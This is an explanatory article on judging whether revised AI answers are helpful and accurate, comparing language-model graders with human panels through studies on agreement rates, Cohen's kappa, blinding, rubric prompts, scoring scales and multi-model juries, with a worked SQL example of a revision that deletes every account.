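# Judging whether revised AI answers are helpful and accurate: model graders compared with human panels

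## What is being judged, and why helpfulness and accuracy need separate checks

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that write text in reply to a request. Often the user ends up with a *revised response*, a new version written to improve on the model's first answer. It can replace the first answer before the user sees anything or after the user has complained. Someone then has to check whether the new version is better and whether the rewriting introduced mistakes into parts that were right. A language model used for this checking is called a *model grader*, and research papers often call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". A *human panel* can do the checking instead, with several people judging the same answers under shared instructions and then pooling their verdicts.

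The reviser can be the model that wrote the answer. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had one model draft an answer, write feedback on it and use that feedback to rewrite it, for up to four rounds. Other systems divide these tasks among several models. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used one model to draft, a second to comment and a third to edit. The second and third models learned from examples of people doing the same jobs. Three to five annotators commented on each answer, and a separate group edited answers to match the comments.

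The fact that an answer was revised is weak evidence that it improved, because neither people nor models revise reliably. Early in the HelpSteer3 project, human editors commonly ignored the comments and made whatever changes they thought were needed. An editing model trained on the good human edits often returned the original answer unchanged.

### Helpfulness, satisfaction and accuracy

*Helpfulness* is how far an answer meets the needs of the person asking. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) defines a helpful assistant as one that always tries to do what is in people's best interests. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models describes helpfulness as benefiting the operators and users the model works with. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give a more practical definition: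 the model should follow instructions and also infer the intention behind them. They note that their raters had not written the requests, so a rater's idea of what the user wanted could differ from what the user actually wanted. The same problem applies to model graders.

*Satisfaction* is how pleased the reader is with an answer, whether or not it is correct. Flattery can raise satisfaction without helping anyone. In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Amanda Askell of Anthropic argues that an assistant may say things that are hard to hear, and that saying them without harshness is a way of caring for the person. Such an answer may be more helpful even if the reader likes it less.

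An answer is *accurate* if what it says is true or matches a trusted source. Ouyang and colleagues measured both. For tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from a supplied text, they counted how often the model made something up. Their new model, InstructGPT, did so 21% of the time, compared with 41% for its predecessor, GPT-3. For statements about the world, they used TruthfulQA, a public set of test questions. They avoided claiming to measure honesty, because that would mean comparing an answer with what the model "believes", which nobody could determine.

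Although a wrong answer is seldom helpful, accuracy needs its own check because judging it usually requires information found in neither the request nor the answer. A careful reader can often tell from those two texts alone whether the answer addresses the request. Failing to address the request and getting the facts wrong also call for different repairs. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a document on how its models should behave, separates misunderstanding the user's goal from making mistakes in a task the model has understood, such as giving a wrong medication dose. Clarifying questions help with misunderstandings, but not when the model has understood the question and has the dose wrong.

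A small example shows the gap. Suppose a user asks how to clear old accounts out of a database, and the first answer recommends this command:

`DELETE FROM users WHERE status = 'inactive'`

A revision tidies the answer up and recommends this one:

`DELETE FROM users`

The commands are in SQL, a standard language for working with databases. `users` is the table that holds the accounts, and the part beginning with `WHERE` limits the deletion to accounts marked inactive. Without it, the database deletes every account. The example comes from *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026). For a controlled study of revision, the researchers deliberately had a model damage good answers.

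The revised command deletes all accounts, but the surrounding text still presents it as a way to clear out old ones. The answer is now neither accurate nor helpful. Users would have no reason to be dissatisfied until they ran the command, because the answer is shorter, reads as well as the first, and clearly responds to the question. A revision can also be accurate but unhelpful, for example if it replaced the command with a correct paragraph on the history of SQL.

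### Three forms of verdict

A judge, human or model, can give a verdict in three forms. The first is a score for a single answer. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors rated overall quality from 1 to 7, while Wang and colleagues' annotators used a scale of words, from "not" to "perfectly" helpful. The second is a choice between two answers, called a *pairwise comparison*, which usually allows a tie. The third is a pass or fail on one criterion. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors also marked, yes or no, whether an answer failed to follow the instruction, made something up or gave harmful advice. A written list of criteria for scoring an answer is a *rubric*. With any of these forms, the judge may also receive a *reference answer*, which the organisers take as correct, for comparison.

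*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes practical drawbacks of both pairwise comparison and single scores. Pairwise comparison takes much more work as systems are added, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of systems. Six systems make 15 pairs on every question, and twelve make 66. Single scores avoid this, but they can miss small differences between two answers and tend to shift when a different model does the grading. Ouyang and colleagues reduced the work of pairwise comparison by asking people to rank between four and nine answers at once, since one ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise choices.

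The form of the verdict also affects which errors it can reveal. An overall score for the shortened database answer combines the missing `WHERE` with clarity, tone and everything else, so a hurried judge might still give it 6 out of 7. In a pairwise comparison, the shorter version could win because it is shorter. A pass-or-fail criterion such as "the command deletes only inactive accounts" forces the judge to check for this error, but someone has to think of the criterion beforehand.

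### A short history, 2022 to 2023

Model grading grew out of human judging. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank model answers, trained a second model to predict which answer a contractor would prefer, and used its predictions as the reward in further training. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Their instructions put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" meant. They picked the more "helpful and honest" of two answers, a single choice that doesn't show which of the two qualities decided it.

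Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, introduced the large-scale use of models to revise and judge answers. In their worked example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model names an app that would do it. Given a fixed instruction to identify what is harmful in its reply, the model writes that the hack would invade the neighbour's privacy. Given a further instruction to rewrite the reply, it advises against the hack. In a later stage, a model instead of a person picked the less harmful of two answers. It made 182,831 such choices, while people still made the 135,296 choices about helpfulness.

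Bai and colleagues also scored the successive revisions with models trained on human preferences. Harmlessness scores rose with every round of revision, while pure helpfulness scores fell. The fall is less of a concern because the most obliging answer to some requests, such as one for help with a break-in, is the harmful one. Still, whether a revision is better depends on which quality is being judged.

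*Self-Refine*, a few months later, also gave an early sign that revision can improve preference scores much more than accuracy. In a dialogue task, GPT-4's revised replies were preferred to its first drafts by 74.6% to 25.4%. On mathematics problems, its share of correct solutions rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. GPT-4 had little room to improve there, but the older GPT-3.5 had plenty, and it stayed at exactly 64.1%. Madaan and colleagues traced this to the feedback step, because on 94% of the problems ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source could identify a wrong answer, the gains in mathematics rose to more than five points. These results show that a method can be very good at producing preferred text while hardly ever finding its own errors, but since the dialogue and mathematics figures come from different tasks, they do not show a single answer becoming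 more pleasing and no more correct.

For some of these comparisons, Madaan and colleagues had people choose between answers without knowing which was which. For others they used GPT-4 instead, and reported that its choices correlated with the human ones at 68% to 82%, depending on the task. In mid-2023, few researchers had systematically tested whether replacing human judges with a model was justified.

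### What the 80% figure counted

Zheng and colleagues ran that test. They wrote 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding, every one with a follow-up question, and named the set MT-Bench. Six models answered. GPT-4 judged all pairs of answers, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, judged at least 20 questions each, which produced about 3,000 votes. Agreement meant the probability that two judges picked at random would give the same verdict on a question picked at random. The headline was that GPT-4 agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. For the first question of each conversation, the numbers were these:

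| Who is compared | Ties left out | Ties counted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 85% | 66% |
| Two people | 81% | 63% |
| Two judges choosing at random | 50% | 33% |

The headline 85% comes from the left-hand column, which excludes ties. This cut the number of votes comparing GPT-4 with a person by more than a third, from 1,343 to 859. Some of those ties were inconsistent verdicts from GPT-4. Zheng and colleagues showed it each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and recorded a tie when its verdict changed. So the 85% covers only cases in which GPT-4 was consistent and both it and the person chose a winner. None of the figures is corrected for agreement expected by chance, as Cohen's kappa is.

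The fair reading is that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other. Its 85% against their 81% comes from a comparison that favors the grader, as Zheng and colleagues explain. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, but a grader that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Against the majority of human votes, with ties left out, an individual person matched 90% of the time and GPT-4 85%, though this test favors the people, since a person's own vote helps to make the majority. On the follow-up questions with ties counted, people agreed with each other 67% of the time and GPT-4 agreed with them 66% of the time.

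Agreement in the study rose from about 70% when the competing models were closely matched to nearly 100% when they were very unequal. A revision is usually close to its first version (the two database commands differ by one clause), so 70% is probably the better guide for revised answers. The study also measured overall preference, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single judgment of helpfulness. A person and a grader who both preferred the shorter database command would have counted as agreeing, whether or not it was correct.

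The result travelled much further than these details. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined 3,334 conference papers on text generation and found model graders in fewer than 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% by 2025. Human evaluation slipped from 51% to 43% over the years they covered. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the grader against people. (Yang and colleagues used language models to read the papers, and did check them: on whether a paper used a model grader, the models matched human readers in 95% of a sample of 110.)

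Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, attribute the spread of model graders to their scale, low cost and flexibility, as well as their reported agreement with people. They warn that such easy grading encourages evaluations that never define what they measure. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, still cite the 2023 figure as background for using model graders on an AI coach for dental hygiene students, where expert grading is slow and expensive. They also caution that graders can agree with one another and all be wrong.

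Human judges cost money and can also miss errors. Zheng and colleagues paid graduate students $20 to judge 20 questions, and specialists cost more. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had people compare pairs of long revised answers, the length made small details hard to track, and the range of topics demanded expertise that no one annotator had. Their annotators, one of them a specialist in code and mathematics, could not guarantee that a revision had introduced no new error. Anyone checking revised answers in bulk therefore has to decide which judge to trust for helpfulness, satisfaction and accuracy, and how much to spend on human judgment for each.

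## How a human panel and a model grader each reach a verdict

A human panel and a model grader both start with a question, an answer, and instructions for judging it. Panel members read the answer separately, so the organisers need a rule for combining their opinions. A model grader writes its judgment in seconds, and a program then has to extract the score from the text. The organisers make many small decisions that aren't visible in the final score, and some of them can change it a lot.

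### A panel at work in Rwanda

Community health workers in Rwanda have limited clinical training, yet they must decide whether a patient can stay at home or should go to a health centre. In *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025) plan to test whether GPT-4 would decide better. Health workers will record 800 consultations, and GPT-4 will read the translated transcripts and give advice that is not passed on to the patients. A panel of doctors will determine the right decision for each consultation.

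The panel consists of 12 general practitioners in four groups of three. Each has a Rwandan licence and at least two years of clinical experience in the country. Before the real cases, they train on the protocol and the rubric and review ten simulated cases. The simulated cases are meant to establish a common frame of reference and reveal disagreements early. For example, one doctor might refer any child with a fever, while another would wait two days.

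On a real case, each of the three doctors in a group first works alone, reading the transcript, making a diagnosis and developing a management plan. Each also rates GPT-4's plan on 5-point scales that cover, among other things, missing information, likely harm, and whether the plan suits the resources a health worker has. The group then averages the ratings. Answers to open-ended questions, such as the diagnosis, can't be averaged, so the doctors discuss the case until they reach a consensus. If they didn't work alone first, the most confident doctor could settle the matter before the other two had formed a view.

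The doctors judge each referral twice, first from the transcript of the consultation alone, and later also knowing how the patient was doing 5 or 14 days afterwards. A referral can be reasonable given what the health worker knew and still turn out to have been unnecessary. Verdicts on revised answers can also depend on what the judge knows, since someone who only reads the shortened database command may judge it differently from someone who runs it on a test database. A comparison between a panel and a grader is fair only if both have the same information.

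### Recruiting people and combining their verdicts

Researchers usually hire crowd workers when they want the reactions of ordinary readers. For *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) paid people on the recruitment site Prolific about £9.95 an hour to rate how toxic or how positive sentences were. Specialist work needs specialist judges, like those in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which tested AI systems on tasks from 44 occupations and had people from the relevant occupation compare the results. The professionals recruited for the project averaged 14 years of experience and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz.

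Specialists are expensive. Senior doctors earned about $9.17 for each answer they evaluated in an earlier Rwandan study, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*. On GDPval, specialists took over an hour on average to make each comparison.

Actual users are a third source of judges. They are best placed to judge whether an answer satisfied them, because they know what they wanted. They are much weaker on accuracy, because people tend to ask about things they don't already know.

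The number of people needed to judge each answer depends on how much they disagree. GDPval used three graders for each piece of work. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, argue that even five to ten is often too few. They fitted a statistical model to real collections of ratings, including one in which five people had rated each of 107,620 items for toxicity. They then used the model to simulate two AI systems, one slightly worse than the other, and checked whether a standard significance test would detect the difference. They found that, for a fixed number of ratings, having as many as 100 people judge each of a few items can be better than having a few people judge each of many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for each rater's habits across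 items, and the number of raters needed rose further, from 40 to 100 on one dataset.

Those numbers would rule out nearly every specialist panel, but they come from questions on which people sincerely differ, such as whether a post is offensive. Factual checks need fewer raters. *MKA* (2026), a test of AI systems on professional tasks, used criteria such as whether a computed value fell within a set tolerance. Three raters were unanimous on 99.7% of the criteria, so a fourth would have added almost nothing. A panel of three is probably enough to check whether a database command is correct, but finding out whether readers like an answer's new tone probably takes more people.

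The rule for combining verdicts can decide the result. Suppose three people rate the accuracy of the shortened database command from 1 to 5. Two of them skim it and give 5, while the third notices that the `WHERE` clause is missing and gives 1. A majority vote yields 5 and an average yields 3.7. A discussion would probably yield 1, because the other two can look at the command again and see the problem. Discussion is less useful for rating satisfaction, because the dissenter hasn't spotted anything the others missed, and the most insistent person may pressure the others into agreeing. To save time, a panel can average scores by default and discuss them only when they are far apart.

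### Hiding and shuffling the versions

Someone who knows an answer is the "improved" version tends to look for improvements. Organisers therefore remove the labels and shuffle which version comes first, for both people and model graders. Shuffling also spreads the effects of tiredness across both versions, so they don't always fall on the one shown last.

Removing labels does not always hide the source. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from file names but did not change the writing, and they acknowledge that graders may have recognised the models anyway. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Revised answers also have giveaways, such as an opening apology or the words "here is the corrected command". Deleting these giveaways improves the blinding, but the judge would not see exactly what the user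 would see.

Organisers can also put the precautions into a grader's prompt. The prompt in *WorkFactory* (2026) tells the grader that the identities of the two systems are hidden, and forbids it to guess them from style or file names or to favour either submission because of its position. The grader must also inspect each submission on its own before comparing them. But when Kohli (2026) tested nine graders in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with a prompt that warned against favouring a position, all nine still leaned towards the answer labelled A. Running every comparison in both orders, as Zheng and colleagues did, is safer. Scoring each answer in a separate prompt, as DeShong and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

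Panel members who are checking a grader must also be blinded to its scores until they have given their own. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people with experience of grading in business schools produced their own rubrics and scores before seeing the automated ones. Their scores correlated only moderately with the grader's, at 0.54 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match in ranking. Yet the same people rated 96% of the grader's scores acceptable or mainly acceptable. People seem to accept many scores that they would not have given themselves, so asking a panel only to approve a grader's scores is a weak test of them.

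### What goes into the grader's prompt

A model grader works only from its prompt, its training and any tools it has. The prompt always contains the answer being graded and nearly always the question. The organisers may also add criteria, descriptions of what each score means, a reference answer and worked examples. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) removed some of these and measured how strongly the grader's scores still correlated with people's. The test answers covered nine kinds of task, including reasoning and following instructions, and each task had handwritten criteria.

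| What the prompt included | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and a reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| A reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

Criteria helped more than the reference answer did, and removing both lowered the performance of Llama, the weaker model, more. Criteria that described only the lowest and highest scores worked slightly better than criteria that described all five. GPT-4o's scores were almost as repeatable without criteria or a reference answer, so a grader can be very consistent while applying a standard that people don't share.

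Many prompts ask for reasons before the verdict, on the theory that a model judges better after working through the answer in writing. Yamauchi and colleagues found that this made little difference when the prompt included criteria and a reference answer. GPT-4o's correlation with human judgments was 0.666 when it gave reasons and 0.664 when it gave only a number. Without criteria or a reference answer, reasons raised the correlation from 0.422 to 0.487. Written reasons are still useful because a person can read them later and see whether the grader noticed the `WHERE` clause.

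Newer models seem to need less guidance. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten recent models decide whether answers to 600 very hard questions were correct, with the right answer in front of them. They tried a minimal prompt, a longer one with examples, and a still longer one with detailed instructions and a procedure to follow. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and barely changed from one prompt to another, and setting the models to reason less before answering made no difference either. (Vaugrante and Hagendorff settled most of the correct verdicts by near-unanimous vote of the graders themselves, which flatters the accuracy figure.)

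The prompt did change the kind of mistake the graders made, with wrongly accepted answers making up 81% of their errors under the minimal prompt and 52% under the most detailed one. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend short prompts because long ones don't improve accuracy. But long prompts may be better for checking revisions, because wrongly accepting a bad revision lets a new error through to the user, while wrongly rejecting a good one means someone has to check it again.

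### A sample prompt

The prompt below applies these findings to the shortened database answer. It separates accuracy from helpfulness, as rubrics for medical panels commonly do. For example, in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians rated answers in 11 domains, including accuracy, safety and communication.

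```
Check one answer to a user's question. The answer may or
may not be a revision. Do not try to guess which.

QUESTION
How do I clear old accounts out of my database?
They have the status "inactive".

ANSWER TO CHECK
To clear out the old accounts, run: DELETE FROM users

REFERENCE ANSWER (other correct answers are possible)
DELETE FROM users WHERE status = 'inactive'

ACCURACY (pass or fail)
Fail the answer if any statement in it is false, or if a
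command would do something other than what the answer
says it does. Ignore tone, length and layout.

HELPFULNESS (whole number, 0 to 5)
0 = following the answer leaves the user no better off
5 = the answer gives the user all they need for the task

For each criterion, quote the part of the answer that
matters most and explain your verdict in one sentence.
Then end with one line in exactly this form:
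{"accuracy": "fail", "helpfulness": 3}
The values in that line are only an example.
```

A competent grader should fail this answer on accuracy and give it 0 for helpfulness. A correct paragraph on the history of SQL would pass on accuracy but also get 0 for helpfulness. The accuracy criterion comes first so that the grader examines the command before scoring helpfulness. It is also general enough to use on other questions.

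The last line is meant for a program to read. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also asked for verdicts in this format, called JSON, and their program treated "True" and "true" as the same. Someone still has to decide how to handle a line that is missing or contains an invalid value such as 7. Kohli gave unreadable verdicts a random label, which did little harm because they made up fewer than 0.1% of the total. Before analysing anything, DeShong and colleagues check for missing scores, out-of-range scores and graders that give every answer the same score. Where they can, they use ordinary code to check answers against known facts. A short program that runs the command on a copy of the database and counts the remaining accounts would settle the accuracy question better than any grader.

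### Choosing a scale

People and model graders both need a scale to score answers. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges treat scales as interchangeable, so that 4 out of 5 becomes 8 out of 10. Twelve graduate students and six models scored the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came in equal numbers from six public test sets, with tasks ranging from rating the similarity of two sentences to rating the quality of a chatbot's answer. The students used the three scales in random order, with the items shuffled and at least about a week between sessions. Both students and models could give fractional scores, such as 3.7 on the 0–5 scale.

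Li and colleagues compared the students' average score for each item with the models' average, using the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). The ICC measures whether the scores themselves match, so it falls if a grader always scores one point higher than people do, while an ordinary correlation would still be perfect.

| Scale | Match between people and graders (ICC) | Average gap, as a share of the scale | Reliability of the people's average (ICC) |
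|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% | 0.957 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% | 0.941 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% | 0.953 |

The 0–5 scale performed best, slightly ahead of 0–100, and the 0–10 scale performed worst. The human graders may partly explain the poor result for 0–10, because they agreed with one another least on that scale, while the models agreed with one another most.

The best scale overall was not the best on MT-Bench, the question set by Zheng and colleagues. There, 0–10 came first among the three scales, with an ICC of 0.570 against 0.517 for 0–5. This result rests on only 25 items and may be chance, but MT-Bench is the part of the experiment most like judging revised answers. The type of task affected the ICC far more than the scale did. On 0–5, the ICC was 0.905 for sentence similarity and 0.517 for MT-Bench.

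Vaugrante and Hagendorff reached an apparently opposite conclusion. In their experiment, finer scales (0–1 with decimals, and 0–100) brought graders slightly closer to people than coarser ones did (1–7, and −3 to 3). Differences between the two experiments could explain the disagreement. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's human raters always used 1–7, and only the graders' scale changed. Their examples also steered graders towards whole numbers on the coarse scales, so a grader whose rating fell between 4 and 5 had to give one or the other. And much of the weaker agreement on coarse scales came from the −3 to 3 scale, on which graders rated sentences as more toxic than people did, probably because the graders treated 0 as "neutral" and not as the midpoint.

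The two studies give little reason to worry about whether a scale runs from 0 to 5 or from 0 to 100. They do give reasons to avoid scales whose numbers have a meaning of their own, and to have the panel and the grader use the same scale for both versions of an answer. DeShong and colleagues go further and prefer criteria that are pass-or-fail or have only a few levels, because they expect experts and graders to agree on them more easily.

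### Repeating the question

An organiser can put the same question to a model grader many times because it has no memory of its earlier runs, whereas a person who has just scored an answer will remember the score. The grader's verdicts may differ between runs, because language models normally choose each word with some randomness, which is controlled by a setting called *temperature*. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely next word, so its verdicts vary far less.

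Yamauchi and colleagues got better results by averaging five runs with randomness than by using a single run at temperature 0, which removes the randomness. GPT-4o's correlation with human scores was 0.666 for the average and 0.635 for the single run. Taking the median or the most common of the five scores helped less. Variation between runs carries information about the answer, and an average can preserve it, as when a mix of 4s and 5s averages 4.4.

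Repetition also shows when a grader has no real preference. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave each pair of answers to the same grader 50 times, in random order. A grader choosing at random would seldom pick the same answer 33 or more times, so fewer than 33 counted as no clear preference. The study then repeated the test at temperature 0, and again with a reworded prompt that meant the same thing.

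More runs cannot correct a mistake the grader makes every time. If it doesn't count the missing `WHERE` clause as a problem, it will approve the command in all 50 runs.

### Juries

A jury tries to solve this problem by using different models instead of running the same one repeatedly. Each model judges the answer separately, and a program combines their verdicts by majority vote, average or median, sometimes giving more weight to models with a better record.

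A majority vote can be more accurate than a single grader, but it cancels only the errors that graders don't share. Suppose three graders are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when all three are right (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 38.4%), for a total of 89.6%. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as one grader.

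Kohli measured how much they share. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair of sentences, and Kohli took their majority verdict as correct. A standard formula from survey research turns the average correlation between the graders' errors, φ, into a number of effective votes for a jury of k graders:

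effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Nine graders with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2, independent graders. Adding more similar graders could never raise that number above 2.6. A majority vote of nine independent graders with the same individual records would have been about 94% accurate, but the real jury was 72.0% accurate, and its best single member was 71.8% accurate. Weighting the votes by each grader's accuracy brought the jury to 72.2%. When all nine graders agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent graders. Asking for written reasons made the results slightly worse because the graders' errors became more alike.

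By the same formula, ten human judges were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. This estimate is rough because it treats the people as interchangeable, but it suggests that a panel gains more from an added person than a jury gains from an added model.

Better models still share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim built a jury from GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026). Each model was right more than 90% of the time on a standard set of paired answers, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth 1.4 independent votes. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, since Google's Gemini models shared errors with one another about as much as models from rival companies did. Mixing six strong models with five weaker ones helped more, producing a jury worth 3.8 independent votes, although its majority was right less often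 than that of the three strong models (91.5% compared with 93.3%). On a second dataset, where the strong models did much worse, the mixed jury's majority was right more often (71.3% compared with 68.0%).

Other evidence is more favorable to juries. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that averaging three models brought the scores more than a third closer to people's. However, they compared the average with a typical grader, whereas Kohli compared the jury with its best member. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also compared juries with their best member, and no jury of three or four clearly beat it in seven sets of graded answers. The benefit of averaging also depends on the type of error. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, each model consistently tended to score too high or too low. Averaging a model that scores too high with one that scores too low cancels much of that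 error, but it doesn't help when all the models get the same fact wrong.

A jury is therefore a sensible choice when nobody knows which grader is best. Identifying the best grader requires some answers with trustworthy verdicts, and Hossain and colleagues suggest using the same answers to choose the voting rule. When they tried this on eight sets of factual claims, with 100 human-labelled examples for each set, a simple majority won every time.

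### Where people and graders need different precautions

Human panels and model graders both judge better when the criteria are precise. With *MKA*'s checkable criteria, two people gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time, and the model grader agreed with people 96.2% of the time. Scale and blinding also affect both kinds of judge.

Panellists get tired, especially over long answers, and they differ in expertise. Organisers can shorten sessions, provide training cases and recruit specialists, all of which cost money. However, panellists can say when a criterion makes no sense or a question lies outside their field.

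The choice of model can make a large difference to the marks. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven models marked student projects that teaching assistants had already marked out of 100. All seven gave lower marks than the assistants, Claude Haiku 4.5 by 6 points on average and GPT-6 Sol by 48. Some of this severity may be because the models had a slightly different rubric and no report on whether the students' code ran. A harsh grader could still largely agree with the assistants about which projects were better. Claude Opus 5.5 marked 41 points lower than they did, but its marks had the highest correlation with theirs (0.74), while Haiku's had the lowest (0.46).

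This kind of harshness does little damage if the same grader scores both versions of an answer, but a great deal if the grader model changes in between. DeShong and colleagues warn that a chosen grader can be out of date within months, and a company that switches to a newer one may see its scores drop by 30 points even though the answers haven't changed. A company can guard against this by recording the exact model and prompt behind every score and grading the original answer again whenever either changes.

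## Measuring how well a grader agrees with a panel

Before trusting a grader with thousands of revised answers, an organiser can have it judge a few hundred that a panel has already judged and measure how often the two agree. The result is easy to misread because the same verdicts can yield an agreement of 85% or a score of 0.32, depending on the formula.

### One table, four numbers

Suppose a panel and a grader each check 100 revised answers for accuracy and accept or reject every one. The panel's members have pooled their verdicts.

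| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel accepts | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| Panel rejects | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

*Percentage agreement* is the share of answers on which the two verdicts match, here 80 + 5, or 85%. Even a program that accepted every answer without reading it would match the panel 85% of the time, because the panel accepted 85 of the 100.

*Cohen's kappa* (κ) subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce. The panel accepts 85% of answers and the grader 90%. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would accept 0.85 × 0.90, or 76.5%, and both would reject 0.15 × 0.10, or 1.5%. Chance agreement is therefore 78%, and

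κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.32

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The grader in the table gained 7 of the 22 points available above chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.32. The program that accepts every answer would score 0.

Neither number shows which kind of mistake the grader makes. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly correct answers that the grader accepts, and *specificity* is the share of truly incorrect answers that it rejects. If the panel's verdicts are the truth, sensitivity is 80 out of 85, or 94%, and specificity is 5 out of 15, or 33%. So this grader approves nearly all the good revisions, but also two out of three bad ones, such as the database command that lost its `WHERE` clause. (The same two rates can be used to correct a grader's overall pass rate, which a later section explains.)

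The specificity figure is based on only 15 answers, and one different verdict would change it to 27% or 40%. An organiser who cares about catching new errors needs a test set with many bad answers, even if bad answers are rare in practice.

Kappa also depends on the share of good answers in the set. A grader that correctly labels 90% of good answers and 90% of bad ones has a kappa of 0.80 if half the answers are good, but only 0.43 if 95% are good. Comparing kappas from two sets of answers is therefore risky unless the sets have similar shares of good answers.

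In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case of high agreement with a low kappa. Three senior law students checked whether a model's legal assessments contained each of four standard steps. The students split on only 11 of 240 checks, so pairs of them agreed 97% of the time on average. Their kappa, in a version for more than two judges, was only 0.14, because almost every verdict was a yes and chance alone would have produced about 96% agreement.

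Three other measures are common. *Weighted kappa* gives partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale, so a 4 against a 5 counts as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. *Krippendorff's alpha* also corrects for chance, and it works with any number of judges, missing verdicts, and either categories or ordered scores. *Gwet's coefficient* estimates chance agreement differently, so it stays high when nearly all the verdicts are the same.

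Gwet's coefficient is 0.81 for the table above, but the program that accepts every answer would get 0.83, so a high value is no evidence that a grader can recognise a bad answer. The safest practice is to publish the table of counts so that readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

### Twenty-one graders on three question sets

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 graders from nine companies, collecting about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. They used three sets of paired answers. In MT-Bench, people had voted for the answer they preferred. JudgeBench has 350 pairs in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and one answer in each pair is objectively correct. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs in which one answer is labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The table shows six of the graders.

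| Grader | MT-Bench, raw agreement | MT-Bench, κ | JudgeBench, κ | RewardBench, κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.745 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.616 |

On MT-Bench, every grader's kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points below its raw agreement. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, and warn that a grader reported to have 85% raw agreement has a kappa of only about 0.48.

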